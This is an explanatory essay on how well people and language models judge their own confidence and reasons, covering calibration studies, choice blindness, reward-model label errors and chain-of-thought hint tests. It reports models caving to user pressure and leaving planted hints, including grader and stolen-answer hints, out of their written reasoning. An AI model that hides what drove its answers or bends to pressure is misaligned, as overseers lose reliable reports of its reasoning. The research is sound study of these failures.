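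The same team devised LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the type of question. A model is given a person's sex and an age they have reached, guesses their age at death, and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. American life tables supply the true probability. For the 1-year range, the models reported 34.2% when the true figure was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, they reported 80.5% when the true figure was 92.0%. This is the hard-easy effect again. Models have no obvious ego to protect, so finding the effect in them fits the view that it comes from noise, though they could also have learned it from human writing. Michael and colleagues compare the models with people tested in earlier research, so how people would do on LifeEval itself remains unknown.

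As in the grammar tests, it also matters whether researchers ask the model how confident it is or read its probabilities. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports that older models typically stated confidence above 80% whether they were right or wrong. The probabilities they assigned to their chosen answers were more often high when those answers were correct, but a user who sees only the stated confidence doesn't have that information.

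A model's stated confidence also depends on how it is prompted. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* found that telling a model to answer as an expert or a layman, or as someone of a particular race or gender, changed its confidence in stereotyped ways but left its accuracy the same. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Presenting a model's answer as though the user had written it reduced the overconfidence.

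Studies also measure different kinds of confidence. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, distinguish confidence that a particular answer is right from confidence that the model can solve the question. A model that solves a problem in seven out of ten attempts should have 70% confidence that it can solve it, but much lower confidence in an answer it has just given that contains an obvious mistake.

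Averaging over many people can make them look better at judging their own accuracy than any of them is. In the football study, the typical individual misjudged their accuracy by 15.7 points, but people's average estimate was only 2 points from their average accuracy because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. ChatGPT missed by 9.4 points in a typical week. Luck accounts for much of the error, since over 15 games even someone who knew their own ability perfectly would miss by about 10 points on average. Sun and colleagues' 4 points is also an average over many people, so it describes the group better than it describes any one person.

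Pooling can also make people look worse. One person may say 60% when another with the same doubts says 80%, so their combined ratings separate right answers from wrong ones less well. In the football study, people's sensitivity was 0.52 when Cash and colleagues pooled all the answers and 0.62 when they scored each person separately. The individual scores are less reliable because each rests on so few predictions.

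### Results for newer models

Several of these models are now old, and later ones are often better calibrated. On LifeEval, the five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had an average calibration error of 0.037, versus 0.150 for the other six. The correlation between their stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the others.

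Results vary widely among 2026 models, and even for a single model. In a question-answering test, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rated its confidence at about 98 out of 100 and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the clean version of the task and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

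GPT-5.6 did far worse at predicting its success on research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave its Sol Ultra version 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. The model's predicted chance of resolving each conjecture averaged 61.7%, but it resolved only 10.3% of them, for a calibration error of 0.513. Resolving nine open conjectures is remarkable, but someone relying on the forecasts would have expected more than fifty. The natural human comparison would be mathematicians predicting which open problems they could solve, and they may also overestimate their success.

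ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, do give a human score. They tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of which were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had a Brier score of 0.103, where lower is better. The human score was 0.105. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 that anyone could expect by guessing at random and always stating 25%.

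The human baseline, however, is one volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. A difference of 0.002 from a single person is no evidence that models have overtaken people in general. The Brier score rewards both accuracy and calibration, so a model can match a person by knowing more while judging its own answers less well.

A larger sample doesn't help if people and models give different kinds of ratings. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models with 1,667 adults on the same set of portraits. The models rated their confidence for every image, whereas people answered a survey question about theirs after finishing. People who rated themselves higher tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.38. This shows that people have some idea of how good they are at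 the task, but not that they know which of their answers are wrong.

Some current models lack even that second kind of knowledge on some tasks. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on judging an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence either was unrelated to whether the answer was correct or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Some models were consistently more confident than others, so a confidence rating mainly indicated which model had given it.

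### Knowing one's own limits

A model could give useful confidence ratings without knowing anything about itself in particular, if it had learned which questions are hard. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested this by asking 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, and then checking whether they could. If models know their own abilities, a model that says it can answer a question should do better on it than a model that says it can't.

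On one set of factual questions, differences in confidence between models barely correlated with differences in performance (0.037), and the correlation disappeared among models of similar overall accuracy. The models largely agreed about which factual questions were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said they could answer. Moran and Whiting found that mathematics looked like an exception because the reasoning models were often solving the problem before saying whether they could solve it.

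They also compared a model's own judgement, sampled 20 times, with the average judgement of all the models. On the factual questions, Claude 3 Haiku's own ratings predicted its correct answers with a sensitivity of 0.62, compared with 0.75 for the group's ratings. But averaging many judgements removes a lot of noise, so a class of pupils might well predict one pupil's results better than that pupil does.

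Moran and Whiting had no human participants, so their results don't establish a difference between models and people. People also rely on general signs of difficulty. In the drawing study, people's and ChatGPT's average confidence in each word had a correlation of 0.88. A person asked "Can you solve this equation?" may well start solving it. Moran and Whiting exclude such attempts because they are looking for self-knowledge that doesn't depend on trying. That is a reasonable aim, but people would have to take the test under the same rule.

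Behavioural tests give somewhat more positive results. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) used methods from animal research to test whether models could act on their confidence instead of just reporting it. Models released since early 2024 showed growing evidence of this ability, although it was coarse, varied with context and seemed different in kind from the human version. Moran and Whiting's results raise the question of how much of it comes from knowing what is hard for any model. These results don't settle whether a model can report what caused a decision, because reasons, unlike confidence ratings, can't be checked against an answer key.

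### When to rely on a stated probability

If models are compared with typical people, the general claim that models are overconfident and people are not is false. Claude Sonnet judged its own trivia scores more accurately than people judged theirs, and people's confidence in individual trivia answers was almost useless, with a sensitivity of 0.50 pooled and 0.55 per person. But the older models in Sun and colleagues' study were clearly worse calibrated than people on the same questions, and a user can't tell from a model's stated confidence alone whether it is better or worse calibrated than people.

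Oppenheimer, one of the researchers on the five studies, told Bittel that people can also reveal doubt through cues such as a furrowed brow or a slow answer, and that a chatbot offers fewer of these cues. A model may therefore mislead its users more often than a person would, even if its stated confidence is just as accurate.

Trained forecasters are a more demanding standard, and a more suitable one for a system that gives probabilities to people who act on them. Weather forecasters, the usual example, make similar predictions every day and soon learn whether they were right, so when they give a 70% chance of rain, it should rain on about 70% of those days. Steyvers and Peters report that feedback and practice in reflective reasoning improve people's calibration, and that training can improve models' calibration too. A model that says 98% and is right 82% of the time is much less calibrated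 than one would want a professional forecaster to be. To measure the gap, researchers would have to give forecasters the same questions, but the participants in Sun's and Cash's studies were ordinary people recruited online.

Experts in a subject may still be poor at stating probabilities. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* found that both neuroscientists and models were more accurate when they were more confident, and called both calibrated. This pattern shows sensitivity, but an expert who is right 60% of the time when 80% sure, and 75% of the time when 95% sure, would show it too while being overconfident.

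Perfect calibration is a useful target, but no person or model in these studies reached it across tasks. Users can sometimes get closer to it than the model does by correcting the model's ratings. If a model was right on 82% of several hundred similar questions that it rated "98%", they can read that rating as 82%. This correction only works for questions of similar difficulty, so it wouldn't carry over to the open conjectures. It also can't add sensitivity, so if a model gives the same rating to right and wrong answers, the most a user can learn is its overall accuracy.

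A common safeguard sends a model's answer to a human reviewer when its reported confidence falls below a threshold, which works only if confidence tracks accuracy. Oliveira (2026), in *The Metacognitive Probe*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash twelve factual questions. The model reported 100% confidence on eleven and 95% on the other, but the automatic marking counted only eight answers as correct. With a threshold of 80%, none of the answers would have gone to a reviewer. On another set of questions, with a scale from 1 to 10, the same model's confidence did track its accuracy, so a developer would need to test the safeguard with the questions and scale that it will use. The developer would also need to check the marking, because at least one answer marked wrong in the study named the right Nobel laureates but included a middle initial that the answer key lacked.

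Showing users a model's confidence can make them more overconfident. In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues let people revise their answers after seeing a model's. This raised their accuracy by 5.6 to 7 points, but their confidence rose by more. Overconfidence increased by 4.2 points among those who saw only the model's answer and by 7.6 points among those who also saw its confidence, who were not significantly more accurate. Showing how often the model has been right on similar questions might work better than showing its own estimate, but the experiment did not test this.

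## Justifying a choice one did not make

Psychologists cannot look up whether a stated reason was the real one, so they arrange the cause of a choice themselves, or secretly change what a person seems to have chosen, and then ask for the reason. They are looking for confabulation, a sincere or fluent account of one's reasons that does not match what caused the behaviour. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested both people and language models for it, using two versions of the same trick.

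### Stockings and detergent

In 1977 the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair nearly four times as often as the leftmost, yet nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position might have mattered, almost everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance.

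In another of their studies, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent, among other things. On average, the word pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but almost none mentioned them as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

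*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) summarises one objection from Smith and Miller's 1978 reply, that an effect measured across a group cannot establish what any particular person could access. The detergent figures illustrate this. Suppose 100 students learn the word pair and 20 say "Tide", but ten of those would have said it anyway. For those ten, "my mother uses Tide" may be exactly right, and the experiment can't identify them.

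The stockings are harder to explain away, because no pair was better than another. But a shopper may really have felt that the last pair was softer, and chosen it for that reason. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical paper on the case, argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, which is what introspection is supposed to reveal. On this view, the shopper could describe the decision accurately without knowing why the last pair felt softer.

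The 1977 studies are also a poor guide to how often people get their reasons wrong, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected such errors. They admitted that their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the people's reports. Smith and Miller reanalysed a related study and found clear evidence that its subjects had access to their mental processes. They recommended asking when people have such access. Later experiments have found that people often know what influenced their decisions.

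### Swapped faces

To answer the objection about groups, researchers need a record of what each individual chose. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked why the person had picked it. Three times per person, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

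People noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26% including those they identified afterwards. They did no better when the two faces looked less alike. Of those who noticed nothing, 84% said they would have spotted such a swap.

Independent raters found the explanations of swapped choices as detailed, emotional and confident as those of real ones. Some were certainly false, because they cited a feature that only the swapped face had, such as dark hair when the person had chosen a blonde woman. Others must have been about the original choice, for example when someone mentioned a smile while holding a photograph of a solemn face. Many could have applied to either woman, so nobody can tell where they came from.

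Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, looked for subtler differences between explanations of real and swapped choices. They counted hedges, pauses, laughter, pronouns and many other features in 391 explanations from 80 new participants, who had detected 27.5% of the swaps. In the longer explanations, people used slightly more nouns and positive adjectives about their real choices, but the explanations from 2005 did not show this difference. With several dozen comparisons, two small differences could easily be due to chance.

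The experiments show that fluency and confidence are poor evidence that a reason is true. Because explanations of real and swapped choices sound the same, the 2005 paper raises the possibility that people make up their reasons for real choices too. The similarity doesn't establish this, since someone who knows the way to the station can sound just like someone who is guessing.

Detection also varies with the pictures and between people. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that, in an experiment with 60 participants, people detected about 34% of swaps between neutral faces but only 18% of swaps between sad ones. With neutral faces, 27 people missed all three swaps and eight caught all three.

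People may also notice a swap and say nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) measured participants' pupils while showing them pictures they had supposedly chosen. Pupils widen with surprise, and they widened after swaps whether or not the person reported anything. Participants also failed to report some swaps they had detected. Grassi and colleagues conclude that many people notice but hesitate to speak up.

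A wider pupil shows that the person registered the mismatch at some level, but not necessarily that they were aware of it. Swaps were also easier to notice than in 2005, since there was no card trick and people looked at each picture for five seconds before speaking. But if Grassi and colleagues are right, some people in these experiments noticed the mistake and went along with it out of politeness, which is a different failing from not knowing what one chose and confabulating a reason for it.

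### The same trick with AI responses

Wu applied the trick to a task people do to help train chatbots. Fifty people recruited online each read 20 pairs of AI responses and selected the better one in each pair. For four of the pairs, Wu showed the rejected response on the next page, under a heading stating that the participant had selected it, and asked the participant to justify the choice. People objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 objected to none.

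One participant had chosen a response that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page showed a response that said Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

This was confabulation, but most of the other unreported swaps were less clear. Wu sorted the justifications by what they drew on.

| What the participant wrote | Share of the 200 swaps |
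|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the response they had selected | 9% |
| Reasons that matched the response they had really selected | 34.5% |
| Reasons that matched the swapped response | 21% |
| General praise that could fit either | 35.5% |

Only the 21% clearly justified a choice that the participant had not made. Wu suggests that people whose reasons matched their real choice had detected the swap implicitly. But they had just read both responses, so they may have accurately described the one they preferred without rereading the page. General praise such as "Good response. I like it" is hardly a reason.

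Wu also used a strict definition of detection. Participants who criticised the displayed response without saying it was the wrong one were counted as having missed the swap. Nine people never objected during the task but described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards, which is consistent with some people noticing and staying silent.

Many participants may not have had strong preferences. Their choices matched the existing human labels for these pairs only 56.1% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Carelessness could explain this, but the pairs may also have been closely matched, since even the researchers who created the dataset agreed with its labels only about 63% of the time. That 91% of swaps went unreported is therefore little evidence of how people would respond if someone reversed a choice they cared about.

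### What the models accepted

Wu then tested 15 language models on 200 pairs of responses. Each model chose a response and explained why. The next message calmly congratulated it on choosing the other response and asked what made that one stronger. Nine models accepted this false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4.1% to 33%.

When a model did accept a choice it had not made, the result could look much like human confabulation. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 called one response unhelpful and repetitive, and chose the other. When told that it had preferred the first, it praised that response for directly addressing the user's request. However, it caught the error in 99 of the pilot's 100 trials.

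In another condition, the user correctly stated which response the model had chosen, but said that they thought the other was much better and that the model should reconsider. Across the 13 models with usable results, the median switching rate was 91.4%. Many models that would not accept a false statement about their choice changed that choice when the user disagreed with it.

This figure is almost identical to the 91% for people, but the two measure different things. The people saw a false record of their choice and were not pressured, while these models saw a correct record and were pressured. Wu did not test how many people would change their minds if a researcher told them to reconsider. Some switching is reasonable when two responses are about equally good, but a judge that switches nine times out of ten adds little to the asker's own opinion.

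### What people and models could see

The comparison of people's 91% with the models' 1.5% is also uneven, because the models' earlier answers remained in front of them.

| | People | Models, first test | Models, choice-only test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier choice in view | No | Yes | Yes |
| Own written reasons in view | None written yet | Yes | No |
| Both responses in view | No, only the swapped one | Yes | Yes |
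| Source of the false account | The page that displayed the response | A message from the user | A message from the user |
| False account accepted | 91% of swaps unreported | At most 1.5% in nine models, 4.1% to 33% in six | Significantly more often in four models, near zero in six |

A model could catch the error by comparing two labels a few lines apart, but people had no label to check and no second response to compare, so they had to remember what they had read. If the page had shown both responses, with their choice marked and their own reasons underneath, they would surely have objected far more often. These figures therefore don't show that models know their own choices better than people do.

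In the choice-only test, Wu first had the models give a label without reasons. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of the false account rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Wu's abstract presents a rise of this size as the general result, but acceptance rose significantly in only four of the 15 models. It fell in one, and six still rejected the false account almost every time.

Wu concludes that some models compared the user's message with their own earlier text, while others went back to the responses themselves. This is plausible, but the label was still there in the choice-only test, so the models that failed still had a record of their choice. They may have given more weight to the user's statement when no written argument contradicted it. Like the people who noticed a swap and kept quiet, a model that goes along with an error may have been able to detect it.

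Seeing an earlier answer can also affect a model in ways unrelated to memory. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that a model tended to stick to an answer it could see when the answer was its own, but not when the researchers attributed it to another model. Some of the resistance in Wu's test may therefore come from a bias towards the model's own answers, which would happen to give the right result there.

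Removing the model's earlier answer to even out the conditions may leave the model with nothing to remember. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told a model to choose secretly among ten options. Its later answers were spread across all ten because it had not settled on any of them. When the researchers wrote a particular choice into the conversation, the model gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. A person who looks away from a page still has some memory of choosing, but a model of this kind may have only the text.

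A closer equivalent of the human test would be to edit the conversation so that the model's own earlier answer names the response it didn't choose. The false account would then come from the record, as it did for people. The model could still object if it judged the two responses again and preferred the one it had originally chosen, but this would test whether its preferences are consistent rather than whether it remembers. People may do something similar. Šekrst and Geld describe a 2021 study by Rebouillat and colleagues in which people's reports about their decisions combined internal evidence with outside feedback, and misleading feedback had more influence when the internal evidence was weak.

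Wu reports a similar pattern in models, which accepted the false account more often when their first preference was weak. However, Wu counted a preference as strong if it matched the human label and weak if it did not. On pairs where human judges often disagree, a model could strongly prefer the response that the original annotator rejected.

Accepting a false account doesn't prove that a model lacks self-knowledge, just as it doesn't prove this of Wu's participants. The nine models' better results don't establish self-knowledge either, since anyone reading the conversation would have spotted the error.

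### When human judgements become the standard

Human choices matter especially here because developers use them to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which response they will prefer. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. People's preferences therefore help define what counts as a good answer, so errors in how people report them can become part of that standard.

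Participants in Wu's experiment made their selections before the swap, so an ordinary system would have recorded what they selected. The result shows that people would be unlikely to catch a system that recorded the wrong choice, not that 91% of such preferences are wrong. Such faults do occur. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, that affected which response counted as preferred in nearly half of the examples. It went unnoticed for months until someone inspected the data by hand.

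Wu argues more broadly that people partly construct their preferences while answering, so the wording and layout of the question affect the result. A preference for whatever is on the right, as with the stockings, would enter the training data as a judgement of quality. Randomising the order of the responses can stop such a bias from favouring one of them, but it adds noise. Wu did not ask anyone to judge the same pair twice, so we can't tell from the study how many of the participants' preferences were unstable.

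Confabulation is a more direct problem when developers collect reasons as well as choices. If a participant says they chose an answer for its accuracy, but the choice depended on its length or position, a model trained on that explanation learns to cite accuracy too. Raters who compare two explanations usually can't see what caused either answer, so they may reward the one that sounds more like a good human reason. The model's explanations could then meet the human standard and still be false.

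People in such experiments can also come to like the rejected option more after being told that they chose it, according to *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014). An annotator who defends a response they did not choose might therefore judge the next few pairs differently, although Wu did not test this.

To see how much wrong labels matter, Wu reversed some of the labels in a public dataset of 160,800 pairs and trained reward models on it. For a small model, the average difference between the scores of preferred and rejected responses halved when 16.3% of the labels were wrong. For a larger model, it halved at 32.6%. The usual check, how often the reward model picks the response people preferred, was much less sensitive. For the small model, this rate fell by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were wrong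 and by 4.5 points when 30% were.

The score difference should be somewhat smaller, because a reward model should be less certain when its labels are less reliable. But wrong labels also made the scores worse at selecting good responses, and when 50% of the labels were wrong, the scores did no better than picking at random. Errors among the closest pairs did far more damage than errors among clear ones. People are probably easiest to mislead on the closest pairs, but nobody has measured how many labels in real training are wrong because people were misled.

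Wu recommends having annotators state their criteria before they choose, and checking whether their preferences are consistent. Šekrst and Geld cite a review of 94 studies in which simply thinking aloud had no detectable average effect on people's accuracy, whereas having to describe or explain their thinking changed their performance. Recording what annotators say as they compare two responses may therefore affect their judgements less than asking them to explain themselves. Developers could also compare these recordings with the reasons annotators give afterwards.

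## Influences a model leaves out of its written reasoning

Many language models already produce something like a recording of a person thinking aloud. Before answering, they write a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning that can run to several pages, and developers read it to see how the model reached its answer. This works only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning it reflects what produced the answer. A model could instead write a sensible argument for an answer it reached for some other reason, as people did when they defended swapped photographs.

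### The hint test

To test faithfulness, researchers usually plant an influence themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to the hinted option, they check whether it acknowledged the hint in its reasoning. The acknowledgement rate is the share of these switches in which it did.

Suppose a model is asked which of iron, copper, aluminium and lead expands most when heated, and it correctly answers lead. The researchers ask again, adding that a Stanford professor of materials science believes the answer is aluminium. This time the model writes that aluminium expands about twice as much as iron and that engine designers have to allow for this, and it answers aluminium. This is a silent switch, because the model never mentions the professor. If it had written that it chose aluminium because an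 expert favoured it, the switch would count as acknowledged. If it had stuck with lead, or had answered aluminium the first time, the researchers would leave the case out, because there would be no evidence that the hint had changed the answer.

Even a switch is imperfect evidence that the hint influenced the answer. A model that was about equally likely to answer lead or aluminium might have switched after any change to the prompt, so the hint may not have caused some of the switches where the written reasoning doesn't mention it.

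### Results from 2023 to 2026

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that models followed cues, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers, but never mentioned them in their written reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

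Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The five hints that added text produced 10,276 switches, about one for every three attempts. The sixth, which moved the target answer to the top of the list, produced only 186. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each model had acknowledged the hint. The average acknowledgment rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Young also scored the same transcripts by searching for telltale words and passing unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

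| Hint | Content of the hint | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, word search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | Tags around the question contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
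| Unethical | Someone got this answer through unauthorized access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Young suggests that training encourages models to flag wrongdoing, which would make them more likely to mention a stolen answer than to admit deferring to an expert. But the professor hint has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other. The word search counted any mention of the professor, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. A model that mentions the professor but argues for aluminium on other grounds can pass the word search and fail Claude Sonnet 4's test.

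Young writes that the models' relative rankings stay stable under both methods, but Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh of the 12 models under one and first under the other. DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8%, nearly double the 39% Anthropic had reported. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a more generous judge. Acknowledgement rates therefore depend heavily on how the hint is worded and who does the scoring.

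The results also depend on whether researchers examine a model's thinking or the shorter answer it then gives the user. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched both parts for words related to the hint. In 55.4% of 10,506 cases the words appeared only in the thinking, in 32.4% they appeared in both parts, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. The true share of unacknowledged hints may be higher, because the search terms included common words such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which a model could easily use for unrelated reasons in a long stretch of thinking.

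Most hint tests put the hint in the user's message, but a model working as an assistant also reads emails and files. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues ...*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as their politics, and asked for an opinion on a related matter, such as a county's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The information came in the user's message or from a tool, and it either stated the preference or left the model to infer it from raw material such as emails. Across the models, 43% to 58% of answers followed the preference, depending on the condition.

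Gema and colleagues then checked whether the models had stated a decision to tailor their answers, a stricter test than whether they had mentioned the preference. Every model stated the decision less often when the information came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points, and also less often when it had to infer the preference.

Planted hints show only how a model treats influences the researchers chose. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) instead looks for influences by changing details of ordinary requests and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. It found cases in which a reasoning model left important parts of its decision out of its written reasoning, so these omissions aren't limited to tests with artificial hints.

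### How a model said it added two numbers

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum, another worked out its last digit from the 6 and the 9, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as taught in school.

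That method justifies the answer, but the model didn't use it. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating human explanations, and learned to add by a separate process during training. The model gave this explanation after answering, so the finding doesn't show that reasoning written before an answer is false. If the model had written out each step and used the results to reach 95, its account could have been accurate.

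We have no equally detailed trace of a person doing the same sum. People can probably tell us if they rounded 59 up to 60 and subtracted 1, but they cannot say how they remembered that 6 and 9 make 15.

### The dispute over silence

In the addition example the model says something false, but a model that leaves the professor out of its written reasoning may not have. Researchers disagree about whether omitting the hint makes the reasoning unfaithful. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, warn that a chain of thought can mislead people who treat it as an explanation. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A network's computation is spread across many parts at once, so any account of it in a few paragraphs must leave things out.

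One study reproduced the usual result with three fairly small models, which failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where they switched answers. It then tested whether the reasoning that omitted the hint had still contributed to the answers. Replacing this reasoning with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. Another test made the models unlearn individual steps of the reasoning. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the transcripts suitable for this test contained a step that affected the answer.

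These results show that written reasoning often affects the model's answer even when it leaves out an influence, but not that a reader could learn from it why the model switched. In the metals example, deleting the remark about engines might make the model answer lead again, but someone who read the remark would still know nothing about the professor.

Zaman and Srivastava also had each model answer every question 128 times. If *n* of these attempts switched to the hinted answer and *c* of those mentioned the hint, the chance of finding at least one mention among *k* randomly chosen switches is:

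faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. For the professor hint, one model, Gemma 3 4B, reached almost 0.9 with 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 0.5. More attempts made little difference for hints in metadata or in a pattern of black squares marking the right answers. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that many of the omissions are due to incompleteness, since a model that could not report the hint would not start reporting it after more attempts.

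Pooling attempts raises this score, just as pooling people raised the human scores on ARC-AGI. If a model mentions the professor in only 13% of its switches, 16 attempts will include at least one mention about 89% of the time, but a user normally sees one attempt and would usually find no mention. Zaman and Srivastava argue that if mentions were a matter of luck, the score would rise similarly for every hint. But a model that mentions the black squares in 0.5% of switches would reach only about 8% after 16 attempts, so the difference between the hints could simply reflect how often the model mentions each one.

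Their best evidence comes from combining the question from one run with the reasoning from another, then measuring how the probability of the hinted answer changed. To measure the hint's direct effect, they added it to the question but kept the reasoning from the run without it. For the indirect effect, they kept the original question but inserted reasoning from the run with the hint that didn't mention the hint.

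| Question | Reasoning | Probability of "aluminium" (invented figures) |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | From the run without the hint | 10% |
| With the hint | From the run without the hint | 25%, a direct effect of 15 points |
| Without the hint | From the run with the hint | 40%, an indirect effect of 30 points |

For the professor hint, all three small models showed an indirect effect on every set of questions, so part of the hint's influence passed through reasoning that never mentioned it. This is good evidence that such reasoning is not always invented afterwards to fit a fixed answer. The results varied with the hint, and the direct effect was generally larger when metadata revealed the answer.

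Zaman and Srivastava used a language model to identify the transcripts that didn't mention the hint. Only 36% of the transcripts it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31% of those that did. Because of these errors, they took transcripts containing none of the hint's words and repeated the tests that removed or unlearned reasoning. The conclusions held.

Another experiment shows how a hint can shape reasoning without appearing in it. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes a test that began with reasoning in which a model had followed a hint, a professor's wrong answer, without mentioning it. Researchers pasted the opening sentences of that reasoning after the same question without the hint, then let the model continue 100 times. The more sentences they pasted in, the more often the model reached the wrong answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that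 this increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for it. The word "Wait", which models often use when they begin to correct themselves, also appeared 30% less often when there was a hint. The hint seems to have slightly biased many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider.

The post on nudged reasoning argues that models mostly write what helps them reach an answer, and that mentioning a hint rarely helps. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) fits this explanation. Models acknowledged more than 80% of correct hints that came as equations, which they could use in their working, but often used simpler hints without saying so.

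Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving out an influence doesn't by itself prove the reasoning unfaithful, and most silent switches can be explained without assuming that the model meant to deceive. But reasoning can be misleading as well as incomplete. If the model mentioned engines only because the professor had favoured aluminium, a reader would be misled about what decided its answer, even though every sentence was true.

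### What people leave out when they think aloud

No published study appears to have given people the same hint test, so nobody knows whether they would acknowledge the professor more often than the models do. The test is also hard to adapt for people because someone who has just answered "lead" will remember it when given the question again, while a model can start with no memory of its first attempt. Researchers would probably have to give the question with the hint to one group and without it to another, and then they couldn't tell which individuals the hint had influenced.

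Suppose 20 of 100 people choose aluminium without the hint and 50 of another 100 choose it with the hint. If the hint put nobody off aluminium, it changed about 30 people's answers. Now suppose 25 of the 50 mention the professor. If the 20 who would have chosen aluminium anyway all mentioned the professor, only five of the 30 whose answers changed did, or 17%. If none of the 20 mentioned the professor, 25 of the 30 did, or 83%. Smith and Miller raised the same difficulty about the detergent experiment.

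Research on thinking aloud offers a partial substitute. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) proposed that people who think aloud report what they are currently attending to, which is held in short-term memory. A report can leave something out because the person never attended to it, attended to it without saying so, or forgot it before someone asked. People often fall silent when a problem becomes demanding, and familiar processes such as recognising a face leave only the result to report. On this account, someone who consciously weighed the professor's opinion would probably mention it, but someone would not if the opinion only made aluminium seem more familiar to them.

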